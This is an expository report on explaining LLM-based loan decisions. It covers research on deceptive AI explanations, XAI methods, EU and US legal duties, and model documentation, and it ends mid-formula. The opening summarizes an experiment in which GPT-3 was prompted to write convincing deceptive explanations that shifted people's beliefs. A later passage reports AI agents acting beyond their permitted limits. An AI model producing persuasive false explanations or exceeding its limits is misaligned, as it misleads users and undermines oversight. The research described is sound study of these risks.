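Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how much more convincing a wrong answer is when it comes with an explanation, in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for false news headlines and "This is FALSE because..." for true ones. 1,192 people rated headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from the AI. Some saw only the label "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation.

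Labelling a false headline as true raised belief in it by about 0.7 points, and an explanation added another 0.3. Labelling a true headline as false lowered belief by about 1.7 points, and an explanation took off another 0.7. Participants learned only afterwards that some feedback was deceptive, so it would have looked like an honest mistake. The results are therefore also some evidence about the effects of ordinary errors, although the researchers had selected the most coherent explanations GPT-3 produced.

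Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones. This finding is weaker because the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance. Honest feedback may also have changed beliefs less because some people were already right. Separately, the researchers mislabelled at least one trivia question, counting "The black box in a plane is black" as true when flight recorders are orange.

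People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. But people believed false headlines less, by about 0.35 points, when the explanation's stated reason did not support its conclusion. The 2025 conference version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, also found that people considered illogical explanations less credible, and it recommends teaching logical reasoning.

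Checking the logic of an explanation would help a loan officer catch only some mistakes. "The applicant is self-employed, so her debts are too high" is a bad argument whatever the file contains. "She missed three payments, and our policy is to refuse anyone who missed two" is a good argument, but the officer has to look at the file to discover that she missed only one.

### Designs that make people check

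Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues explain some of the conflicting results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. People in their experiments solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided.

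An explanation of a loan decision is easier to check if it points to the evidence. An officer can check "missed payment on 3 March, bank statement, page 2" in seconds, but would have to reread the whole file to check "weak repayment history". Such references help only if people use them, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. Part of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to open sources. The links were also real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

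The bank could instead require officers to record their own decision before seeing the model's. That takes longer, and the 2021 experiment suggests officers would dislike it. The bank could reduce both problems by requiring it only when the model recommends refusal.

### Guidelines in place of explanations

Barman, Wood and Pawlowski argue in *Beyond transparency and explainability* (2024) that most users of LLMs need practical guidelines more than explanations. They compare an LLM to a car, whose driver has to know the rules of the road but not how the engine works. They think users should learn which tasks to give an LLM, how to write and revise prompts, and how to check the results.

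*Beyond transparency and explainability* objects to XAI mainly because users often can't act on what they learn from it. A user who finds out that one phrase strongly influenced a reply still doesn't know whether the reply is right or biased, or how to get a better one. But anyone can learn to look for contradictions, odd wording and suspicious sources. The paper also argues that focusing on explainability fails to address the different needs of user groups.

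Barman and colleagues argue that each guideline should suit a particular audience and task, reduce both the number and severity of mistakes, and not make the work much harder. They also want guidelines tested to see whether they improve results, but they offer their own only as examples and leave the testing to future research.

The results on sources and contradictions support some of this advice. Kim and colleagues also tested advice on prompting. After the 16 participants had answered their questions with ChatGPT, the researchers showed them sample prompts, such as asking how confident it was or why it might be wrong, and had them repeat the tasks. People gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19. The prompts did lead them to ask for sources more often. Sixteen people are too few to establish whether such advice helps, but clearly its benefit can't be assumed.

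Guidelines also go out of date. Suppose a bank tells its loan officers to recheck every sum because its model adds badly. After an update, the model adds correctly but overlooks letters at the end of the file, so the officers are checking the wrong thing. Barman and colleagues accept that guidelines must change with the technology. The bank would have to repeat its tests after every update, including updates that the provider doesn't announce.

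Someone also has to know where the model fails. Barman and colleagues concede that XAI is probably the starting point for any sensible guideline. Ordinary testing can show much of where the model fails, and a bank can tell officers to check reminder letters without knowing why the model misreads them. But tests reveal only the failures that occur on the test files. Understanding why a model fails can help predict others, as when Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict that very long lists would confuse a model.

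For lending, the most important limitation is that guidelines are for people who use the model. Loan applicants don't use it, so they gain little from guidelines, just as a pedestrian gains little from knowing how to drive. The bank could advise refused applicants to compare its reasons with their own bank statements, but this helps only if the refusal letter gives specific reasons. Good guidelines could replace some of the explanations that loan officers receive, but not an explanation that the bank has a duty to give the applicant.

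### Explaining the people and procedures around the model

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, also doubt that ordinary users gain much from looking inside an LLM. They ask what a student using ChatGPT for homework could do after learning what activates neuron 2142. They still want explanations, but ones that cover what people did as well as what the algorithm did, because people and AI systems make decisions together. They judge an explanation by whether someone can act on it, for instance by correcting an input, contesting a decision or using the system differently.

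Their main example is a record of who did what with the system's recommendations, when and why. In an invented case, a salesman offers a client the price that an AI tool recommends, and the client walks away. The tool had accurately listed the factors behind its price, but it did not show him that 65% of his colleagues had rejected its recommendation, or that a director had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic.

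A loan officer could use a similar record. If colleagues had recently overruled most of the network's recommendations to refuse applicants with hospital letters, the officer would have a reason to read the letter in the current file. The record could also help the applicant. Because the refusal is the bank's decision, an explanation should include whether an officer reviewed the recommendation and why they agreed, which no analysis of the network could reveal.

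Ehsan and Riedl describe two further approaches:

- Software can break a difficult question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check. A loan officer might ask the model how many payments the applicant missed in 2024. A wrong answer is a reason to distrust the recommendation, though a right one doesn't show that the model used the correct number when it made its decision.
- Developers can reveal gaps between the conditions they designed a system for and those in which people use it. If they tested the loan model only on salaried applicants, the screen could state this whenever the applicant is self-employed.

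The evidence for these ideas is less direct than the evidence on sources. Ehsan and Riedl report that records of colleagues' decisions helped users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare judge when to trust an AI. They also cite a design study in which 43 AI users found it useful to know about gaps in a system. They don't report whether people made more accurate decisions in either study.

Colleagues' decisions can also be wrong. If officers tend to overrule refusals for applicants who resemble themselves, showing their decisions to others could spread the bias. A complete record of the bank's procedures also wouldn't show whether the applicant's postcode changed the model's output.

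### What the bank should test

The participants in the main experiments with LLMs answered trivia, judged headlines or assessed answers to exam questions. They were not loan officers checking real files or applicants who had been refused a loan, so under the audience principle, the bank should test its explanations separately on each of these groups. It should measure whether officers catch more of the model's mistakes, and whether applicants can find a false or improper reason and challenge it.

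Satisfaction is a poor substitute for either, because a false letter can satisfy people too. The bank could instead give volunteers an applicant's documents and a refusal letter with a planted error, such as citing a debt the applicant had already repaid, and count how many find the error.

The evidence also complicates the intelligibility principle. Kim and colleagues suggest that the qualities that make an explanation clear and convincing may also cause people to rely on it too much. Letters still need to be clear, since applicants can't check what they can't understand, but they should also be easy to check, with a few specific facts and a reference to the document that contains each one.

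Testing on loan files is harder than testing on trivia because the bank often doesn't know the right decision. It never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can avoid this problem by planting factual errors in files that clearly meet its lending policy and checking whether officers notice the wrongful refusals.

The test also needs many wrong recommendations. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. The bank would need about 700 independent judgements of wrong recommendations for each version of the explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. If the model errs on 5% of files, that means 14,000 ordinary files per version. Planting errors in half the test files would reduce the number to 1,400, but officers who keep finding mistakes will probably check more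 carefully than they do at work.

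## Legal duties to explain a decision

An explanation that does well in tests with applicants may still not meet the bank's legal duties. Those duties depend on where the applicant lives and, in the European Union, on how much of the decision a person made. EU applicants can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and possibly on the AI Act, and applicants in the United States can rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

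### Automated refusals under the GDPR

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

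These rules may still apply to a bank when a loan officer signs off on the decision. In its 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The score in that case came from an outside agency, but a bank whose officers approve nearly everything their own model recommends would be in a similar position. The bank has a much better argument that people make the decisions if its officers read each file and often overrule the model.

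Article 22 also generally bars automated decisions from using health data and other special categories of personal data unless the person has explicitly consented or legislation allows their use for a substantial public interest. Suppose the loan file contains a letter explaining that the applicant missed two payments while in hospital. If the decision is fully automated, the bank would probably need explicit consent before the model could use the letter, even in the applicant's favour.

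### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading judgment on what an applicant can ask for. A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company argued that the logic was a trade secret, lost in court in 2019, and still supplied nothing more.

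CK had received a score indicating very good credit standing and was told that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. The Vienna court that later heard the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment that had lost her the contract. The court's expert thought the company should disclose the formula, CK's value for each factor, the ranges of data that received the same value, and a list of scores from the surrounding 12 months so that she could check the result.

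The Court of Justice held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company must provide this explanation even when the processing is complex.

This makes two of the seven principles legal requirements. "Actually applied" requires faithfulness, and "concise" and "intelligible" rule out sending the applicant 600 influence scores. A bank that lets an LLM decide would have difficulty complying, because it has to explain principles that nobody can read from the network.

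The Court said that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A bank can find this out by editing the loan file and rerunning the model, but it must edit the file consistently. If the applicant's income appears on the form, three payslips and a bank statement, changing only the form makes the documents contradict each other, and the model may react to the contradiction. Because the Court left the decision to the national court, a bank can't assume that this explanation will always suffice for a model that reads text as well as numbers.

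Another part of Article 15 gives CK the right to check the data itself, including data that a company has generated about someone, such as a credit profile. A loan applicant could use this right to ask for the facts that the model extracted and discover that it had counted one missed payment as two. If the bank stores the model's chain of thought, the applicant could argue that it is also personal data because it consists of statements about them, but the Court had no reason to consider that argument.

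A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. A bank that rents its model from a provider may not have the parameters to hand over, but it does have its prompts, records and test results.

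### Duties to applicants, deployers and authorities

The EU's AI Act contains several transparency duties, but only one entitles a refused applicant to an explanation. Annex III of the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so all the duties in this table are relevant to the bank's system.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Who receives the information | What it requires | Start date for a loan system |
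|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The bank | The applicant, on request | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 11 | The system's provider | Authorities | Technical documentation of the design, logic and performance | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's provider | The deployer | Instructions covering the system's abilities and limits and how to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 |
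| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | The people who supervise the system | A design that allows effective human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The applicant, on request | Clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, on the wording |

*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) criticises the AI Act for its silence on explainability, but its discussion of the Act concentrates on Article 13, which is about helping a deployer interpret and use a system. The applicant's right to an explanation is in a different article, because instructions that help a loan officer use the system don't give the applicant reasons for the decision.

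Article 50 also causes confusion. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes transparency as the main new compliance focus from August 2026, but transparency here means informing users and marking AI-generated content. A label saying that AI wrote the refusal letter would not explain the refusal.

If the bank turns a general-purpose language model into a system for assessing loans, it can become the system's provider as well as its deployer, and would then have to write the technical documentation itself.

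Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it covers decisions a deployer takes "on the basis of" a system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. So the applicant would rely on the GDPR when the model decides alone, and Article 86 could fill the gap when an officer really weighs the model's recommendation.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

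The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 11, 13 and 14. For the uses listed in Annex III, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment changes neither its text nor its date. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that 2 August 2026 is still the start date for provisions without dates of their own. A bank could easily conclude from a summary such as Mondaq's that Article 86 had moved too, because Mondaq reports that the application date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, has moved to December 2027.

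Article 86, as worded, already applies, but two other provisions make it uncertain whether an applicant can use it. The article applies only if the system is high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Section 1, which has been postponed.

The exemption for existing systems in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle to the Article 86 right to an explanation. If a high-risk system was in service before Chapter III starts to apply in December 2027, "this Regulation" applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. If the exemption includes Article 86, no loan applicant can use the right before then, and a bank that never redesigns its system might avoid the duty to explain indefinitely. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, so few banks could rely on the exemption for long.

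The amendment's preamble supports a narrower reading. It describes the exemption mainly as a way for providers to keep supplying an unchanged system without new requirements or certification, which has little to do with a bank's duty to explain a refusal. But the exemption refers to "operators", a term that includes deployers. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a cautious bank would answer such requests.

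An applicant also has to know that AI was involved before asking about it. The Act will require deployers of systems like this one to tell people that AI is being used, but that duty is in Section 3, which has been postponed. The GDPR already requires the bank to disclose automated decision-making, at least when no person takes a real part in the decision.

### Specific reasons under US law

Lenders in the United States must tell applicants why they were refused, or that they can ask for the reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The rule, which Chung and colleagues quote, requires a statement of reasons that is specific and indicates the principal ones. A lender can't satisfy it just by citing internal standards or saying that the applicant's score was too low. "Your overall profile indicates elevated risk" would almost certainly not meet this requirement.

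The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It allows a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either people who only just qualified or all applicants.

These comparisons can produce different results. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for repayment history and 10 for time in the job. People who only just qualified average 45 and 15, so the applicant's larger shortfall is in repayment history, at 25 points against 5. All applicants together average 50 and 45, so by that comparison the larger shortfall is in time in the job, at 35 points against 30. A letter could list both factors, but if there were 20, the choice of comparison might determine which ones the applicant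 heard about. Shapley values raise the same problem of choosing a baseline, but here the regulator has narrowed the options to two.

An LLM assigns no points to factors, so a bank that uses one needs another way to identify the principal reasons. Chung and colleagues infer that the rule excludes any black box that prevents the lender from isolating those reasons. This is right in practice, although the rule governs the reasons, not the type of model. A bank could still comply if it could reliably establish the reasons by testing altered files.

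### Ranking ten methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which XAI methods best suit each of the Act's duties. They collected 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the ten methods that at least ten of the surveys cited. All ten can explain many types of model.

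The researchers scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it names only factors that influenced the output, whether it misses any, and whether it explains similar cases similarly. A legal expert on the team determined which properties each article requires. Mandatory properties had a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The researchers grouped the properties into faithfulness, robustness and complexity, took a weighted average within each group, and then averaged the three results. Methods that explain only single decisions were ruled out for Article 11, which requires documentation of the whole system.

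| Duty | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86, for the applicant | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for the deployer | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
| Article 11, for authorities | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

Anchors searches for a short rule that is nearly always enough to produce the same output, and RuleSHAP uses SHAP to select a set of rules. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how the average output changes with one feature.

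The ranking for Article 86 is closer than it looks in the table. DiCE, a method that looks for small changes to the input that would reverse a decision, scores 0.8 for faithfulness, 0.4 for robustness and 0.8 for complexity. The researchers' formula gives it a total of 0.67, the same as RuleSHAP. CEM, a method similar to DiCE, also totals 0.67. DiCE's robustness score is low because its answers vary between runs, for which it was rated 1. If a bank could make the answers repeatable enough to be rated 4, DiCE would match SHAP's total of 0.80. DiCE also produces the kind of answer that the Court of Justice suggested might satisfy the GDPR.

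The rankings therefore depend heavily on the scores for each property, which are expert judgements. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and Sovrano and colleagues then changed every one. The rankings held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this doesn't test the scores. They also say that a high total does not prove compliance.

None of the ten methods was designed for language models. SHAP gets full marks for naming the right factors only with exact values, and the researchers acknowledge that approximations can be less faithful. A bank could feasibly compute exact values for a loan file only by scoring a few long passages instead of tokens, and an applicant can't dispute a reason like "passage 7 scored 0.3". A bank can't conclude from this study that SHAP would make its LLM compliant.

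The list of requirements is more useful to the bank than the ranking, because the bank can check any proposed explanation against it, including one produced by a method the study didn't cover. The researchers read Article 86 as requiring an explanation to name all the factors that mattered and no others, stay stable across similar cases and be short.

### Three explanations the bank could send

The bank could explain a refusal by citing its own criteria and the facts that counted. For example, it could say, "We refuse applicants who missed two or more payments in the past three years, and your file shows two." This is accurate if an officer or a scorecard applied the rule. If the LLM made the decision, the bank knows only that the lending policy was in the prompt. If the bank ran 100 files that the policy would refuse and the model approved 30 of them, the policy would be a poor description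 of how the model decides. The "equal weighting" principle in CK's case may have had the same fault, since it apparently had not produced the refusal.

Attribution scores describe the model's behaviour more directly, but they depend on the baseline, and someone still has to explain them in words. If a page of a bank statement gets a high score, the reason could be a missed payment, a low balance or the address at the top. An employee who writes "missed payment" in the letter is guessing unless the bank has changed only that item and rerun the model.

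An explanation written by the model itself is the easiest kind to read, but it is also the hardest to defend because it may be plausible yet unfaithful to how the model reached the decision. A duty to explain what was "actually applied" is not met by a reason that is merely convincing.

The safest choice is to make the decision with a scorecard and report its result. In the earlier scorecard example, the applicant's points came from two missed payments and a short time in the job, and the applicant would have been approved if either fact had been different.

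A letter that mentioned only the missed payments would contain a true counterfactual but would be risky in the United States, because both facts were arguably principal reasons. A better letter would state both facts, cite the documents that contain them, and explain that a language model extracted the facts and a scorecard made the decision. That letter would meet much of what the GDPR, Article 86 and the US rule require. The applicant would still need to check the extracted facts against the documents.

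If the bank still lets the LLM decide, it should give only reasons that it has tested by altering the file. Even then, it might miss a principal reason, because the decision may have depended on a combination of details that nobody thought to change.

### When the explainer has something to gain

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the law shouldn't rely on post-hoc explanations. Developers who want to fix their own model have good reason to look for an accurate explanation. A bank facing a complaint about a refused application would prefer one that makes the refusal look justified, while the applicant wants grounds for overturning it.

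This conflict matters because the bank chooses the method, baseline and settings for a post hoc explanation, and often no single correct explanation exists to compare the result with. In the small loan file, changing the baseline alone reversed the ranking of the missed payment and the short time in the job. The bank could send whichever ranking it preferred without stating anything false. An applicant who sees only the explanation can't detect this. An examiner with full access to the model could, but Bordt and colleagues point out that such an examiner can test the model directly and has little need for the bank's explanation.

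CK's case fits this description well. The company had a commercial interest in keeping its method secret, and CK couldn't find out why it had rated her as it did, even with an order from the authority and a court judgment in her favour.

Regulators can remove some of a lender's choices about how to explain a decision. The US commentary already limits the comparisons a lender may use, and a regulator could also fix the method and settings before any dispute arises. This would make it harder to pick a convenient explanation, though a lender could still choose its model with the prescribed method in mind.

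Explanations also differ in how easily someone can check them. The statement "With one missed payment we would have approved the loan" is either true or false of the model, and a court could have an expert check it by rerunning the file. Such statements are a good answer to the charge that no correct explanation exists, but the bank can still choose which one to give. If ten different changes would each have reversed the refusal, the bank can mention the least embarrassing one. Applicants would be better protected if they could choose the changes, for instance by asking what would have happened with a different postcode.

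Explanations can still be useful to an examiner with access. An auditor who could test thousands of possible changes needs some idea of where to start, and influence scores can provide one. But the auditor would produce those scores independently, so their usefulness does little to justify the explanation that the bank sends to the applicant.

On balance, the argument makes a convincing case against letting a lender choose a method and send fitted scores, but a much weaker one against specific claims that an independent person can check. Chung and colleagues have a related worry that legal duties will turn explanation into "box-ticking" and give people a false sense of security.

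### How financial supervisors treat models they can't explain

Banks also answer to financial supervisors, who want to know whether a bank understands and controls the risks of its models. *Managing Explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, finds that many existing guidelines on model risk do not mention explainability. They require it implicitly, through rules on documentation, validation and independent review. These rules are hard to satisfy with a complex AI model, and harder if the model belongs to another company.

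One suggestion is that supervisors may have to let a bank use a model it can't fully explain if the model performs better and the bank assesses and manages the risks properly. When banks use models to calculate the capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict complex AI to certain types of risk or set a minimum requirement that applies even if the model's result is lower. These measures limit the damage from a wrong result without requiring anyone to know how the model reached it.

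Financial supervisors have begun to address AI in their guidelines. Canada's banking supervisor published a guideline on model risk in September 2025 that covers AI models and takes effect in May 2027. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Under both, the controls depend on the risk of each use, so a bank would face lighter demands for a model that summarises meetings than for one that assesses loans.

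This approach suits a supervisor, who is concerned with thousands of loans and can accept a known rate of error, but it does much less for one refused applicant. The Court of Justice accepted no exception for complex processing, so a bank that can't explain an automated refusal can't use better performance across the whole portfolio as a defence under the GDPR. The bank might therefore satisfy its financial supervisor about the loan model and still breach its duty to the applicant.

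## Publishing documentation and opening the model to outsiders

A supervisor or customer who can't get an explanation of a model can still ask what its developer built it from, what it can do and where it fails. Developers put this information in documentation, which describes the model in general but not why it produced "decline" for a particular loan application. Liao and Vaughan distinguish functional understanding of what a model can do, which documentation supports, from mechanistic understanding of how it works, which most explanation methods aim for.

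Suppose the documentation for the bank's model shows that it wrongly refuses 4% of creditworthy salaried applicants and 9% of creditworthy self-employed applicants. A loan officer would then know to reread the files of self-employed applicants. A self-employed applicant whom the model refused would learn that such mistakes are fairly common, but not whether the model had made one in their case.

### From datasheets to system cards

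*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining why it was collected, what it contains and which uses to avoid. The idea came from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. Mitchell and colleagues extended it to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card states the intended uses and gives separate test results for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

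That format suits a classifier with a single task. LLM developers now often publish longer system cards, which also cover safety tests and the filters around the model. OpenAI released one for GPT-4 in 2023.

Newer model cards aren't always more informative. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 card described how the company detected misuse and when it suspended users, while the later o3 card contained far less on the subject. It also found that model cards and technical reports often omit basic facts, such as model size and architecture.

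### What the AI Act requires, and who receives it

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and include most LLMs. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, contains these duties:

| What the provider must prepare | Who receives it | Does an open-source model qualify for an exemption? |
|---|---|---|
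| Technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes, unless the model poses systemic risks |
| Information on the model's abilities and limits | Companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems | Yes, unless the model poses systemic risks |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Nobody in particular, since the article doesn't require publication | No |
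| A sufficiently detailed summary of the training content | The public | No |

If the bank builds its loan system on a rented model, it is entitled to the information for companies that integrate the model. The provider may withhold trade secrets, but the information it shares must give the bank a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. A bank that downloads an open model might receive neither of the first two documents. It would have the parameters and whatever the developer had published about the model's architecture and use, and would have to find the model's weaknesses itself.

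The applicant gets only the public summary. To get reasons for the refusal, they have to rely on their rights under the GDPR and possibly Article 86.

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts wrote in 2025. Its Model Documentation Form specifies who receives each entry. Companies like the bank receive the acceptable use policy, the types of input the model accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. Only authorities can request some other entries, including how much computation training took and how the provider looked for bias in the data. A lender would have good reason to want the entry on bias, but the provider doesn't have to share it.

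A signatory must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after releasing the model. This could matter to an applicant who disputes a refusal long after the bank has replaced the model.

By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues studied had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and AI21 Labs had not signed. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

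The Commission's template for the public summary covers public datasets, licensed data, user data, synthetic data and text collected from the web. For web text, a large provider has to list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content it took. The bank might learn from the list that the training data included a forum about consumer credit, but not which posts the model had processed or whether any of them affected how the model treats missed payments.

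### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

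The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office. The public summary is the only document that anyone can notice is missing, so it was an obvious place to start.

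Another set concerned security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, links the Commission's requests to incidents in which AI agents acted outside their permitted limits. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

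The Commission also wants to rely less on what providers tell it. etailment reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* adds that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and that people can report suspected breaches through a complaint tool or a separate whistleblower tool. An employee who knows that a provider's documentation is false may help the office more than further documentation from that provider would.

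### California's law on frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report covering the model's intended uses, a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

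The public therefore gets more information about risk assessments in California than under Article 53, under which authorities receive a model's evaluation results on request. But the Californian law has a much narrower subject, catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that unfairly refused loans to thousands of people would almost certainly fall outside that definition. The maximum penalty is also far lower, at $1 million per violation, and developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish.

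### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, measures how much companies disclose about their main models. The latest edition, from December 2025, has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four cover the data, labour and computing used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Seven of the 13 companies it assessed prepared reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered public information on the other six, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time.

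The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, but the median was only 35. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that neither shares any information about its training data, its models' risks or how it reduces them. The weakest areas were these:

| Area | Average score | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
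| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight companies disclose nothing about its size, languages or subject matter |
| Use of the model | 25% | No company gives detailed figures on how much people use its main model |
| Computing | 26% | Only IBM and Writer disclose how much computation the final training run took |
| Impact | 29% | Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI score zero on who uses their models and in which products |
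| Acquisition of training data | 31% | Only IBM names the sources of its licensed data |

The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Much of the fall since then comes from changes in which companies were scored and how. The nine companies that appear in both of the last two editions dropped by only five or six points on average, but the four newcomers averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall figure down. Wan and colleagues also made the indicators stricter and kept only nine of them unchanged.

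There is still good evidence that some companies have become more secretive. Meta's score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs used to disclose that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens but no longer gives a figure. OpenAI stopped naming its computing supplier. The index also reports that only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

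Google defends withholding exact figures for computation by arguing that, combined with other details, they could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. Anthropic repeated one sentence about protecting its competitive advantage for 27 of the 100 indicators. Some of this concern is probably justified, but IBM disclosed enough to earn all 34 points for data and other resources and still sells its models.

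Publishing the parameters does not guarantee good documentation. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released the parameters of their models in the study but scored 32 or less. Companies that sell mainly to businesses did much better, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) suggests using the index as a list of questions for a supplier. A bank about to sign a large contract is more likely to get answers than a researcher.

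The index can't show whether a disclosure is true or whether the model is any good. Its scores reflect effort as well as openness, since companies gained nearly ten points on average by responding to the researchers' initial scores. Every indicator is also worth one point, so a chart of a developer's departments counts as much as a measure of how far the training data overlaps with the test questions. The overlap measure would be much more useful to the bank, because it could show whether a model that got 90% on a test of credit law had memorised the answers. None of the 13 companies adequately discloses this overlap.

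### Tracing an answer to the training data

Documentation describes the training data as a whole. The surveys' category of explanation by example also includes methods that connect one output to particular training documents. Koh and Liang brought one such method, influence functions, into modern machine learning in 2017. For a training document z, the influence is

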